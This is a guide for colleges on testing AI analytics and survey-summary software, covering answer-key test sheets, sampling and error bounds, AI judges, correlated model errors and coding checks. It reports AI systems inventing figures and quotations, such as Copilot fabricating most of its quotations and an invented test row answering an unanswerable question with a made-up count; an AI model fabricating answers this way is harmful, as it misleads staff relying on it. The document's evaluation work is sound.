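The testers first discard runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a lost database connection. They score the rest on several measures, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partial and 0 for no. They mark a measure "unknown" when the test had no basis for a verdict. Unknowns don't count towards the average, but the testers report how often they occurred, so that readers can see when a high score is based on few verdicts.

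The trial ran 50 questions three times each on two versions of the assistant, "Fast" and "Reasoning", for 300 runs in total. Fast stopped early on 73% of its runs and Reasoning on none. Reasoning used real data in 73% of its answers, compared with 21% for Fast. Fast failed the check for valid runs, so under the method's rules its quality scores should not be trusted, and Reasoning's results are more useful.

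Reasoning changed its tables or its interpretation of the question between runs on 41 of the 50 questions, and only one question was fully stable. Two tables can produce the same figure, so these changes don't mean that 41 answers were wrong, but staff who asked a question again might have been getting an answer to a different one.

Ten finance questions had complete answer keys. In 30 runs on these questions, Reasoning did not use the required table 15 times and skipped the required breakdown 27 times. One answer comparing first-quarter revenue with the year before came within about 0.3% of the correct figures, but it used the wrong table and left out the steps needed to explain the change.

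Failing an answer that is only 0.3% off may seem harsh when a department head wants a rough total, and marking the method could penalise a good approach that the expert hadn't thought of. Using the wrong table matters more for a figure that the college will report every year, because the gap between that table and the official one may grow. It also matters when someone asks why a figure changed, because the breakdown is most of the answer.

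The results come from one company's data and anonymous model versions, so the rates don't transfer to a college, though the time estimate might. Each entry in the answer key took an experienced data scientist a few hours, including the second analyst's review. At three hours each, 50 entries would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. A key for simple counts should take much less time, and a college could save the full process for its most consequential questions.

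### A sample test sheet

This sheet is for an invented college with 9,000 students. Its analysts tested version 4.2 of the software on a frozen copy of the records and used a separate copy for the planted students. Money figures count as correct if they are within $0.1 million of the answer key.

| No. | Question and type of test | Expected | Software's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key: How many students did we have at the fall 2025 census? | 9,000 | 9,000 | Right |
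| 2 | Key: What was our first-year retention rate from fall 2025 to fall 2026? | 75.0% | 72.0% | Wrong |
| 3 | Key: What was our tuition income last year, after scholarships? | $61.4 million | $61.38 million | Right |
| 4 | Key: How many bachelor's degrees did we award last year? | 1,412 | 1,412 | Right |
| 5 | Sum: Break down fall 2025 enrolment by home state. | Parts add up to 9,000 | In-state 7,310, other states 1,240, abroad 390; total 8,940 | Fail |
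| 6 | Rewording: "How many nursing students are there?" and "What's the headcount in nursing?" | Same figure | 412 and 412 | Pass |
| 7 | Repeats: What was the average credit load of part-time students? (three runs) | Same figure | 6.8, 6.8 and 7.1 | Fail |
| 8 | Narrower filter: How many students are on probation? How many first-years are? | Second figure no higher | 640 and 218 | Pass |
| 9 | No answer: How many students left because of cost? | States that the records give no reasons | "214 students left for financial reasons" | Fail |
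| 10 | Planted: How many biology students are there, before and after adding four invented students, two of whom count? | Rise of 2 | 531, then 534 | Fail |

The software did what it should on five of the ten rows, but calling it "50% accurate" would be meaningless because only the first four rows compare an answer with a known figure. One of those four answers is wrong, but four questions are far too few to estimate an error rate.

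In row 5, the software dropped 60 students with no recorded home state. In row 10, it counted an invented student who had withdrawn before the census. Row 6 passed, but an analyst who calculated the figure separately got 388. The software's answers to both wordings had included 24 pre-nursing students, whom the college doesn't count as nursing students. The vendor can probably correct rows 2, 6 and 10 by adding definitions to the semantic layer. The college should then test the corrected version on new questions, because the vendor has now seen the original ones.

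## How many answers to check and what the result shows

The invented college's four questions with known answers were too few to estimate an error rate. To do that, it needs to draw a few hundred answers at random and have someone establish the correct version of each.

### Drawing the sample

The audit trail is the best source for the sample because it holds the questions staff actually asked. Before purchase, a trial period can produce an audit trail. An analyst numbers the stored answers, picks 300 with a random-number generator, and works out each figure independently. At five minutes per answer, this takes 25 hours.

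PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, requires that every item have a chance of being selected, ideally from the whole period under audit. A sample that leaves out August can't show how accurate the software was that month. The standard also warns that sampling recorded items won't reveal unrecorded ones, so the college should ask whether the trail includes questions the software declined to answer or crashed on. When auditors testing a control can't check a selected item, they ordinarily count it as a failure. A college can do the same with an answer whose query is missing, so that the least traceable answers stay in the test.

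A vendor's folder of examples is not a random sample of the product's answers, so it can't show how often the product is wrong. A product that gets 20% of its answers wrong still gets 8,000 right in every 10,000, so the vendor could easily fill a folder with 300 correct ones.

As with student comments, the total number of answers hardly matters unless it is small. If 1% of the answers in a trail of 10,000 are wrong, a random sample of 300 will miss all of the wrong ones 4.7% of the time. For a trail of ten million, the chance is 4.9%. For a trail of 1,000, it drops to 2.8%, because the sample is then 30% of the total.

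### No errors in 300 answers

Suppose the analyst finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all answers is wrong, the chance that n independent answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. For 300 clean answers it gives 1%, and the exact figure is 0.99%, so the result supports a claim of "below 1%". The bound means that if the rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 answers would be this clean no more than about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is near 1%.

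*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations, but only for samples of more than 30. The PCAOB standard has a matching example, in which 60 items without a fault support a limit of 5%.

Supporting a very low error rate takes a very large sample. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 clean checks to support Pieces Technologies' rate of 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, those checks would take one person working full time about 13 years.

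The rule also holds only if the reviewers notice every error. If they miss one error in ten, 300 apparently clean answers give an upper limit on the error rate of 3/(0.9 × 300), or about 1.1%.

### When the sample contains errors

Many people calculate a margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of answers checked. If the sample contains no errors, this formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

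The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. Its upper end is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few errors as were found, or fewer. Its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many, or more. The upper bound in the last column instead puts the whole 5% on one side, as the rule of three does.

| Answers checked | Wrong | Rate in sample | Exact 95% interval | 95% upper bound |
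|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 9 | 3% | 1.4% to 5.6% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.3% | 4.0% |

In a spreadsheet, `=BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n-x)` gives the exact upper bound on the error rate for x errors in n answers. Bowyer and colleagues prefer other methods, such as the Wilson interval, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a purchase, an interval that is too wide does little harm.

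A college should choose the sample size before it starts, rather than adding answers until the rate looks good, and it should allow for some errors. Suppose it will accept a product whose upper bound is below 2%. A sample of 150 answers with no errors would just pass, but a product with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of achieving that. With 1,000 answers, the college can allow up to 12 errors, and the same product has a nearly 80% chance of passing.

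These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but answers from the same conversation often aren't. If the analyst draws 30 conversations with ten answers each, and a misread definition makes every answer in a conversation wrong, 300 correct answers provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then nearly 10%. Drawing single answers from many conversations largely avoids this problem.

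### Errors in a whole report

The formula for Tortus's clinical notes also applies to reports. If each of a report's 20 statements has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of reports (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one error.

If errors tend to occur together, fewer reports contain one, but those reports contain more. The share of reports with an error stays between 1% and 20% however the errors are distributed. If errors are independent, the rate per statement has to be about 0.26% to keep 95% of reports free of errors, and showing that takes nearly 1,200 statements checked without finding an error. When people will act on whole reports, it's simpler to sample whole reports and count each one as right or wrong.

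### Checking high-stakes answers more heavily

If a trail contains 10,000 answers and 1,000 of them concern uses at level 3 or 4, a random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of these high-stakes answers. Even if all 30 were right, the upper bound on the high-stakes error rate would be nearly 10%. The college can instead draw 150 answers from the high-stakes group and 150 from the rest.

Suppose the analyst finds 6 errors among the high-stakes answers (4%) and 3 among the rest (2%). Pooling them as 9 in 300 gives 3%, which is too high for the whole trail because the high-stakes group gets half the weight but makes up only a tenth of the answers. The analyst should instead project each group separately. 4% of 1,000 is 40 wrong answers and 2% of 9,000 is 180, for an estimated total of 220 in 10,000, or 2.2%. The high-stakes group still needs its own figure, because the overall average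 would hide its upper bound of 7.7%.

The rule of three also works for individual groups, with n as the number of answers checked in that group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety for separate age groups and sexes.

Some answers should be checked individually rather than sampled. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. At a college, that includes every level 4 use.

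### Recomputation by a second program

Programs can check far more answers than people can. The most direct method is to have a second program calculate the same figure and compare the two. For example, a fixed query that an analyst has written from the official definition of the retention rate can check every retention answer the software gives, with almost no extra work. This method can't check answers to questions that nobody foresaw, because no query will have been written for them.

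For those questions, a college could have another AI model write the second program, but two programs may share a mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program from the same specification. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points, and changing the model or the programming language didn't reliably prevent this.

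Running three programs and taking the majority result reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which had failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three still failed 419 times because at least two of its programs were wrong on the same cases.

At a college, two programs could likewise both take "retention" to cover all students, so the second one also needs the written definition.

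Simpler programs can look for warning signs in the database, as the RADAR system's checks do. *SQLens* (2025) also uses such signs, but finding faulty logic usually requires comparing the query with the question.

### A second AI model as judge

A language model can make that comparison, and many vendors use one, but how well it works varies a great deal. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2025 test in which the best models were about 75% accurate at detecting queries with the wrong meaning. Newer models probably do better, but the AI reviewer missed three quarters of the errors in one answer key, so a college should measure how well a model judges answers before relying on it.

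Two rates describe a judge: the share of wrong answers it catches and the share of correct answers it clears. Suppose that it catches 80% of errors, clears 97% of correct answers, and flags 5% of the software's output. The error rate is not 5%, because some of the flags are mistaken and some errors have no flag. If e is the true error rate, then

0.05 = 0.80e + 0.03(1 − e)

e = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 2.6%

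Of 10,000 answers, about 260 are wrong. The judge flags 208 of these and misses 52. It also flags 292 correct answers, so it flags 500 answers in total.

This correction is old, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The result is sensitive to the judge's error rates, which people have to measure by labelling some answers themselves. The estimate falls to 1.3% if the judge really clears 96% of correct answers and rises to 3.8% if it clears 98%.

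Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that allows for this uncertainty. Suppose people have labelled 440 correct answers and 60 wrong ones to measure the judge, roughly the split the researchers' rule recommends here. The interval for the error rate then runs from about 0.2% to 4.6%. If people had instead checked 500 random answers and found 13 wrong, the exact interval would be narrower, from 1.4% to 4.4%. Finding 60 wrong answers would also be hard, because at this error rate people would have to check about 2,300 random answers.

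When errors are rare, a judge like this is a poor way to measure how often they occur. Lee and colleagues found the same on one public test, where none of seven AI judges beat human checking for precision. On an easier test, a judge did. The judge is much better at finding errors to fix. In the example, 42% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 2.6% of answers overall, so an analyst with limited time should read the flagged ones first.

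A judge's rates can also change with the software it checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores judges by adding the two rates and subtracting 1, so a useless judge gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The judge in the example gets 0.77. On biology questions, one real judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same correction to both models led to the wrong one being rated better with high confidence. The college should therefore measure the judge again when a vendor changes its language model.

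### Combining many machine judgments with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a better way to use the judge for measurement, which starts with an estimate from a human-checked sample and adjusts it using machine judgments. In each of the paper's demonstrations, treating the machine's predictions as correct produced an interval that missed the true value.

For a college, the calculation looks like this:

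estimate = h + λ × (F − f)

Here h is the share of a random sample that people found wrong, f is the share of the same sample that the judge flagged, and F is the share it flagged among all the other answers. The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people check 500 answers and find 16 wrong (3.2%). The judge flagged 6% of those 500, but only 5% of the rest. The sample apparently contained more troublesome answers than usual, so with λ at 0.4 the estimate moves down:

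3.2% + 0.4 × (5% − 6%) = 2.8%

According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased. A judge that flags far too many answers does so in both groups, so the subtraction removes the excess. But the answers that humans check must be a random sample.

With the judge from the worked example and 10,000 answers, the best value of λ is about 0.4, which makes 500 human checks roughly as precise as 700 would be without the judge. Setting λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even choosing λ from the data helps only if human and machine judgments are correlated strongly enough. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human checks. That threshold is 0.2 for 27 checks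 and under 0.05 for 500. Marks of right and wrong don't follow a bell curve, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

Saving 200 checks is worthwhile, but it won't make 50 human checks as informative as 5,000. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that counting machine labels as if they were human ones leads people to plan samples that are too small. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) refine the method by directing more human checks to the answers the machine judges are least certain about, then reweighting the results. This is the same idea as sampling high-stakes answers more heavily.

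### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Vendors sometimes offer agreement between several models as proof that an answer is right. If the models made mistakes independently, this would be strong evidence. One that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5% would both accept the same one only 0.5% of the time. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the case where mistakes are correlated:

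shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With a correlation ρ of 0.3, which is in the range they measured, the 0.5% becomes 2.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The nine judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some "errors" were debatable, and several of the models are now old.

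Tests with clearer answers and newer models show the same pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, exact interval 3.0% to 8.1%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among those models could have answered those problems correctly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) also found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would explain.

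Choosing a judge from a different company helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using readings of their internal activity to tell whether each accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of taking the readings. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

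When two models make the same mistake on a college's data, the cause will often be a missing definition. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes et al., 2026) describes tables in which "green energy" sometimes includes biomass and sometimes doesn't. Two models that see only the column name can both get the meaning wrong, even if they come from rival companies.

The college can expose some shared errors without an answer key by putting a claim and its opposite to both models separately. "More first-years returned this fall than last fall" and "no more first-years returned this fall than last fall" can't both be true, so if both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. When Gorbett and colleagues tried this on models' written answers, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say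 yes. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The college can look for those errors by having people check a random sample of the answers on which the software and the judge agree.

### Rare and serious errors

The error rate may be the wrong thing to measure. A college may not care much about a 1% error rate if most of the errors are trivial, but it will care about one answer that wrongly removes 400 students from a scholarship list. If such an answer occurs once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. If it occurs once in 10,000, the chance is 97%.

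The objection is correct, and a somewhat larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Staff can also add checks for the errors that would do the most damage and run them on every answer. Ordinary code can stop a list from going out if it removes more than a set number of students, if a department's headcount exceeds the college's enrolment, or if a figure has moved by more than 10% since last year. Staff can also try to provoke the error by planting student records in a test copy of the data, some that belong on the list and some that don't.

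These checks have the opposite weakness. They find only the errors staff thought to look for, and the number found doesn't give an error rate, because staff chose to check where they expected problems. A random sample can reveal an unexpected kind of error if it is fairly common. Both methods can miss an error that is rare and unexpected, which is another reason to check every level 4 decision individually.

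## Checking summaries of student comments

Random sampling also works for student comments, but a query can't determine what a comment means, so a person has to read each one in the sample. The checks depend on whether the software sorts comments, writes about them, or does both, as many products do.

### Sorting comments and writing about them

Explorance's MLY uses a classifier to sort comments into fixed themes. In June 2026 the company launched an MLY model for the National Student Survey (NSS). About 357,000 final-year undergraduates in the UK answered the survey in 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Why UK Universities Partnered with Explorance to Solve NSS Comment Analysis*. Six universities helped to develop the model: Bristol, Liverpool John Moores, Manchester, Nottingham, Strathclyde and Westminster. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Explorance launches AI model to analyse NSS feedback*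 that the model has ten themes, seven of which match areas of the survey. A rival classifier, Student Voice AI, splits comments into sentences and sorts each sentence, according to EdCentral.

The other design gives the comments to a language model, which writes a summary. Watermark's *Course Evaluations & Surveys Release Notes for August 28, 2025* (2025) announced such a feature for instructors at US institutions. A guide from Baylor University (2026) shows that instructors see takeaways, sentiment, categories and recommendations for each course. Some systems summarise in stages. *Teaching at Scale* (2025) describes one that a large engineering college uses for teaching evaluations. A complaint left out at an early stage is unlikely to reappear later.

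### What a classifier can still get wrong

Explorance's claim that MLY creates nothing new is true of the classifier, but a classifier can still choose the wrong theme or miss the right one. According to Explorance's *How MLY Identifies SEI, EEI, ELI and Alert Topics in Comments*, the model calculates the probability that a comment belongs to each topic and applies the topic if the probability exceeds that topic's threshold. Each threshold balances wrong labels against missed ones. Suppose the threshold for workload is 0.6. A student who writes "I gave up my job to keep up with the reading" doesn't use the word "workload", so the comment might score 0.45 and be left out of the workload count.

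Explorance trains MLY only on comments that three people independently interpreted the same way. This keeps muddled comments out of the training data, but students will still write them. A buyer should ask whether the company's test comments passed the same filter, because if they did, its accuracy figures will overstate how well MLY handles a real survey.

The list of themes can also mislead. In the University of St Andrews' version, workload comes under "Learning Opportunities", so a dean who reads that students criticised their learning opportunities may not realise they meant workload. Course materials appear under both that theme and "Learning resources", so one complaint about late slides could count twice.

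Some comments get no theme, as a survey officer at Strathclyde warned in Smith's article, and this affects percentages. If 2,000 of 10,000 comments have no category and 1,200 mention workload, workload comes up in 12% of all comments but 15% of the categorised ones. Student Voice AI avoids this problem by categorising all "valid" comments, which leaves open what counts as valid. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tested three language models on German survey answers, points out that empty or nonsensical answers are common in any survey, and that AI coding could give a very different picture from human coding.

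### Matching quotations to comments

The easiest check is to search the stored comments for every quotation in the summary. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) checked quotations this way after asking Microsoft Copilot in September 2024 to analyse five published sets of health research data. They searched for each quotation as a whole, then for three consecutive words from it, then for keywords, and counted it as fabricated if they found nothing similar. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotations were fabricated.

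The original researchers' papers also had missing quotations, an average of 15%. For one of those papers, only 15 of the 54 interviews were public, so some of its missing quotations may be in the other 39.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) blamed the test's design, which gave Copilot a whole dataset and every step of the analysis in one prompt. De Paoli reanalysed one of the five datasets with GPT-4o, one interview at a time, and reported that all 273 resulting quotations can be linked back to the data. Copilot had fabricated seven of its eight quotations on the same dataset. How a product feeds comments to its model therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a buyer can't judge that from the model's name. Both tests used interviews and models that are now old, but a college has little need to rely on these results when it can run the search itself in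 minutes.

The college should keep its own numbered copy of the comments, since Explorance deletes uploaded comments from MLY's back-end after two weeks. A search of that copy for the summary's quotations has to allow for redacted names and translations. It can also show whether the quotations come from the whole file. Copilot took most of its quotations from the first two or three pages, even when the file had more than 150 pages.

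Someone should then read the full comment behind each quotation. "The teaching was excellent" may exactly match the start of "The teaching was excellent until our lecturer left in week three".

### Tracing each theme to its comments

The next check is whether the comments counted under a theme belong there. In MLY, a user can open these comments by clicking on the theme's count. They can then take 50 at random and mark the ones that don't fit. MLY's "most representative comments" are a poor substitute for a random sample, because they are the 5, 10 or 20 that scored highest for the topic, according to Explorance's *Student experience intelligence (SEI)*. Mistakes are more likely among the comments with low scores.

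A reviewer first needs to split a written summary into statements. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) counts each theme and its frequency as one statement, such as "workload, in 12% of comments". The software should be able to list the comments it used for each statement, including vaguely worded ones. For example, the sample summary in the St Andrews guide reports a "significant pattern" of bias and then cites one comment. A reader would have to open the alerts to find out how many comments made up the pattern.

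Here too, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* reports a hallucination rate of 1.2% when the researchers counted only passages that did not support the label the AI had given them. That rate rose to 8.6% when they also counted labels on the interviewer's own words, and the error rate reached 12.4% when they included partial matches. A survey tool could similarly mistake the wording of a question for part of the student's answer.

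Tracing finds comments that shouldn't be in a theme, but it can't find the ones that the software left out.

### Coding a random sample without seeing the labels

To find those, two people need to read a random sample of all the comments, including the uncategorised ones. They work separately from the same written definitions and don't see the software's labels. The usual measure of how well they agree is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

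κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hiding the labels matters because people tend to go along with a label they can see. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), two trained coders working independently reached a kappa of 0.59 on teachers' messages to an AI tool and 0.30 on its replies. The figures rose to 0.81 and 0.83 in a verification stage.

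Suppose a college has 10,000 comments and the software reports workload as a theme in 12% of them. Two readers code 400 comments drawn at random. They agree on 378 (94.5%, kappa 0.82). After discussing the other 22, they settle on 72 comments that mention workload (18%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 22%). The software's 12% is below that interval, so it undercounts. The real total is probably near 1,800 comments rather than 1,200.

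| | Readers found workload | Readers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software applied the theme | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Software did not | 29 | 323 | 352 |
| Total | 72 | 328 | 400 |

The software found only 60% of the workload comments (43 of 72), but 90% of the comments it labelled as workload were labelled correctly (43 of 48). Someone who checked only those 48 comments would have been quite satisfied with the software.

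Simple agreement also hides the problem, because a program that never applied the workload theme would still have matched the settled labels on 82% of the comments. The software agreed with each reader on 91% of the comments, and the readers agreed with each other on 94.5%. The gap in kappa is wider. In this example the software's kappa with each reader is 0.65, well below the 0.82 between the readers, so its misses look like more than ordinary differences of opinion.

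The college should report 18%, with the interval. It shouldn't also raise the other themes' figures by half, because each theme has its own threshold and its figure may be too high. If the dashboard shows learning resources at 15%, the college can't yet tell which of the two themes students mention more often.

Kappa is much less reliable for rare themes. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a language model looked for one feature in 100 random survey answers, and each marked only 9 to 13 of them. Kappa was 0.80 between the two people, and 0.71 and 0.66 between the model and each person. The interval around 0.80 ran from 0.56 to 0.96, so the sample couldn't show whether the model was really worse.

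### Looking separately for reports of harm

A random sample can miss rare comments as easily as rare errors. If 10 of the 10,000 comments report harassment or a risk of suicide, a sample of 400 has about a two-thirds chance of containing none of them.

MLY gives each comment an alert score from 0 to 100 and shows those that score at least 50, though customers can change that threshold. Version 3.1 sorts alerts into categories such as harassment, discrimination and mental wellbeing. At St Andrews, a staff group reviews every alert. This is good practice, but it only catches false alarms, because the group doesn't see serious comments that score below the threshold.

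A college can lower the alert threshold to 20 for one survey and have someone read every comment that scores between 20 and 50. If real reports appear among them, the usual threshold is too high. Staff can also search for particular words and add invented comments to a test copy. Some of the invented comments should avoid alarming words, for example "I stopped going to the lab because of how he behaves when nobody else is around." The people who review alerts need the original text, since redaction may remove the detail that makes a comment serious.

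A written summary can't replace alerts, because a good summary of the main themes could leave out a single comment in 10,000, even if someone needed to act on that comment the same day.

### How AI coding compares with human coding

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared language models with people on student feedback or similar text. None of those described here tested MLY, so they show what can go wrong but not how well the product performs.

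*Incorporating Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* (Bowden, Mohanakrishnan and Thompson, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 343 answers in which medical students explained drawings of their feelings about dissecting a body. Two people each coded half of the answers with 14 themes, and ChatGPT coded them under three sets of instructions. The AI and the people agreed 82% to 84% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the method might be nearly ready for use. But most themes don't apply to most answers, so much of that agreement was that a theme was absent. The AI missed 43% to 49% of the themes that people had marked, and people had not marked 35% to 41% of the themes it applied. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.43 to 0.50. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that agreement can reach 82% despite this many mismatches.

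A Korean study of university course evaluations, *LLM을 활용한 대학 강의평가 서술형 문항 응답 분석 및 적용 연구*, shows a similar gap. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 90% for both sentiment and topics, but its macro F1 score, which weights rare and common categories equally, was 0.73 for sentiment and 0.60 for topics (1 is perfect). The study attributes the lower topic score to blurred boundaries between topics.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 903 answers from PhD students across Europe. The model and the human coders made up their own codes and then grouped them into themes, so the comparison measured whether they put the same answers together. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is identical, agreement was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes. Agreement on codes ranged from 0.35 for a question about money to 0.85 for one that asked for any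 other remarks. The paper calls this close to human consistency, which it puts at 0.68, but that figure compares one person's themes with the same person's codes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show how well two people would have agreed.

*LLM sentiment quantification reveals selective alignment with human course-evaluation raters* (2026) found that some models could not reliably analyze the sentiment of course evaluations, even after training.

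### When the readers disagree

All of these studies treat the human labels as the standard, but that standard is doubtful when people disagree. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI tool. They measured overlap by dividing the number of codes two coders shared by the number either had used. The average was 0.52 between people, even after three rounds of practice, and 0.30 between people and models. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model.

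The models look clearly worse on those figures. The researchers then showed another expert pairs of code sets without revealing who or what had produced them. When the expert had a preference between a person's codes and a model's, they chose the person's 51.5% of the time, which is no real difference. But the results varied a lot by model. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%.

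The expert also sided with the models on some codes where the people had agreed with each other fairly well. The expert endorsed the code for English language skills 61% of the time when only a model had applied it and 30% of the time when only a person had. But for support tailored to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. There was only one expert, and another might have sided with the people more often. Still, the result means that two readers who agree can both miss the same thing, so a third person should look at a sample of the comments where both readers disagree with the software.

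If two readers can't agree on which comments fit a theme, its definition is probably too vague to support a percentage, and the college should rewrite the definition or merge the theme with a similar one. Where some disagreement remains, the college can report a range. In the workload example, both readers chose 62 of the 400 comments and at least one chose 84, so the share is between 15.5% and 21%, depending on how strictly the theme is applied. The lower figure is still above the software's 12%, but its interval runs from about 12% to 19%, so it is much weaker evidence of an undercount.

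## Checking predictions about individual students

A risk score is easier to check than a label on a comment, because the student eventually leaves or stays. But by then it is too late to help anyone the score missed.

A promise that the software doesn't hallucinate is of little use here, as it would have been for Houston's teachers. A program that gave every student a 20% risk would never invent anything, but it would be useless to advisers. To test the scores, a college can run the software on past students, check whether about 20% of those given a 20% risk had the predicted outcome (and likewise for other percentages), compare its predictions with those of a simple rule, and compare its errors across groups of students. Finding out whether advising based on the scores helps anyone requires a different kind of test.

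### What 78% accuracy hides

Suppose a college has 10,000 students, of whom 2,000 leave within a year. A model correctly flags 70% of the students who leave and wrongly flags 20% of those who stay.

| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 6,400 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 7,800 of the 10,000 students, so it is 78% accurate. Predicting that every student would stay would be 80% accurate, but it would give advisers nobody to call. The model gives them a list, and 47% of the students on it leave, compared with 9% of the rest. If advisers called 3,000 students at random, they would reach only about 600 students who leave.

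A buyer should therefore ask for the four counts in the table instead of the accuracy. Percentages based on these counts can still mislead. The 1,600 false alarms are 20% of the students who stayed but 53% of the students on the list, and a vendor will probably quote the 20%. The counts also depend on the cut-off for flagging a student. Flagging fewer students produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the students who leave, so a buyer comparing two products should set both to flag the same number of students, ideally the number advisers have time to call.

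### Scoring a past cohort

To get those counts, the college takes students who started a few years ago, has the software score them, and compares the scores with what happened. The software must use the records as they stood on the day it would have issued the scores. In today's database, a student who left in November has no spring registration and few credits, so the model would seem to predict a departure that the data already showed. Using copies saved at the time, such as a census table, prevents this. The vendor also must not have used these students' records to fit the model.

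In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a risk model from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario. They used only information the college had at enrolment, a total of 46 inputs such as high-school grades, English scores, age and part of the postal code. But they chose their test students at random from the same years as the students used to build the model. International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, so a model could pass that test and still do badly on next year's students. Testing on a later cohort is harder and more realistic.

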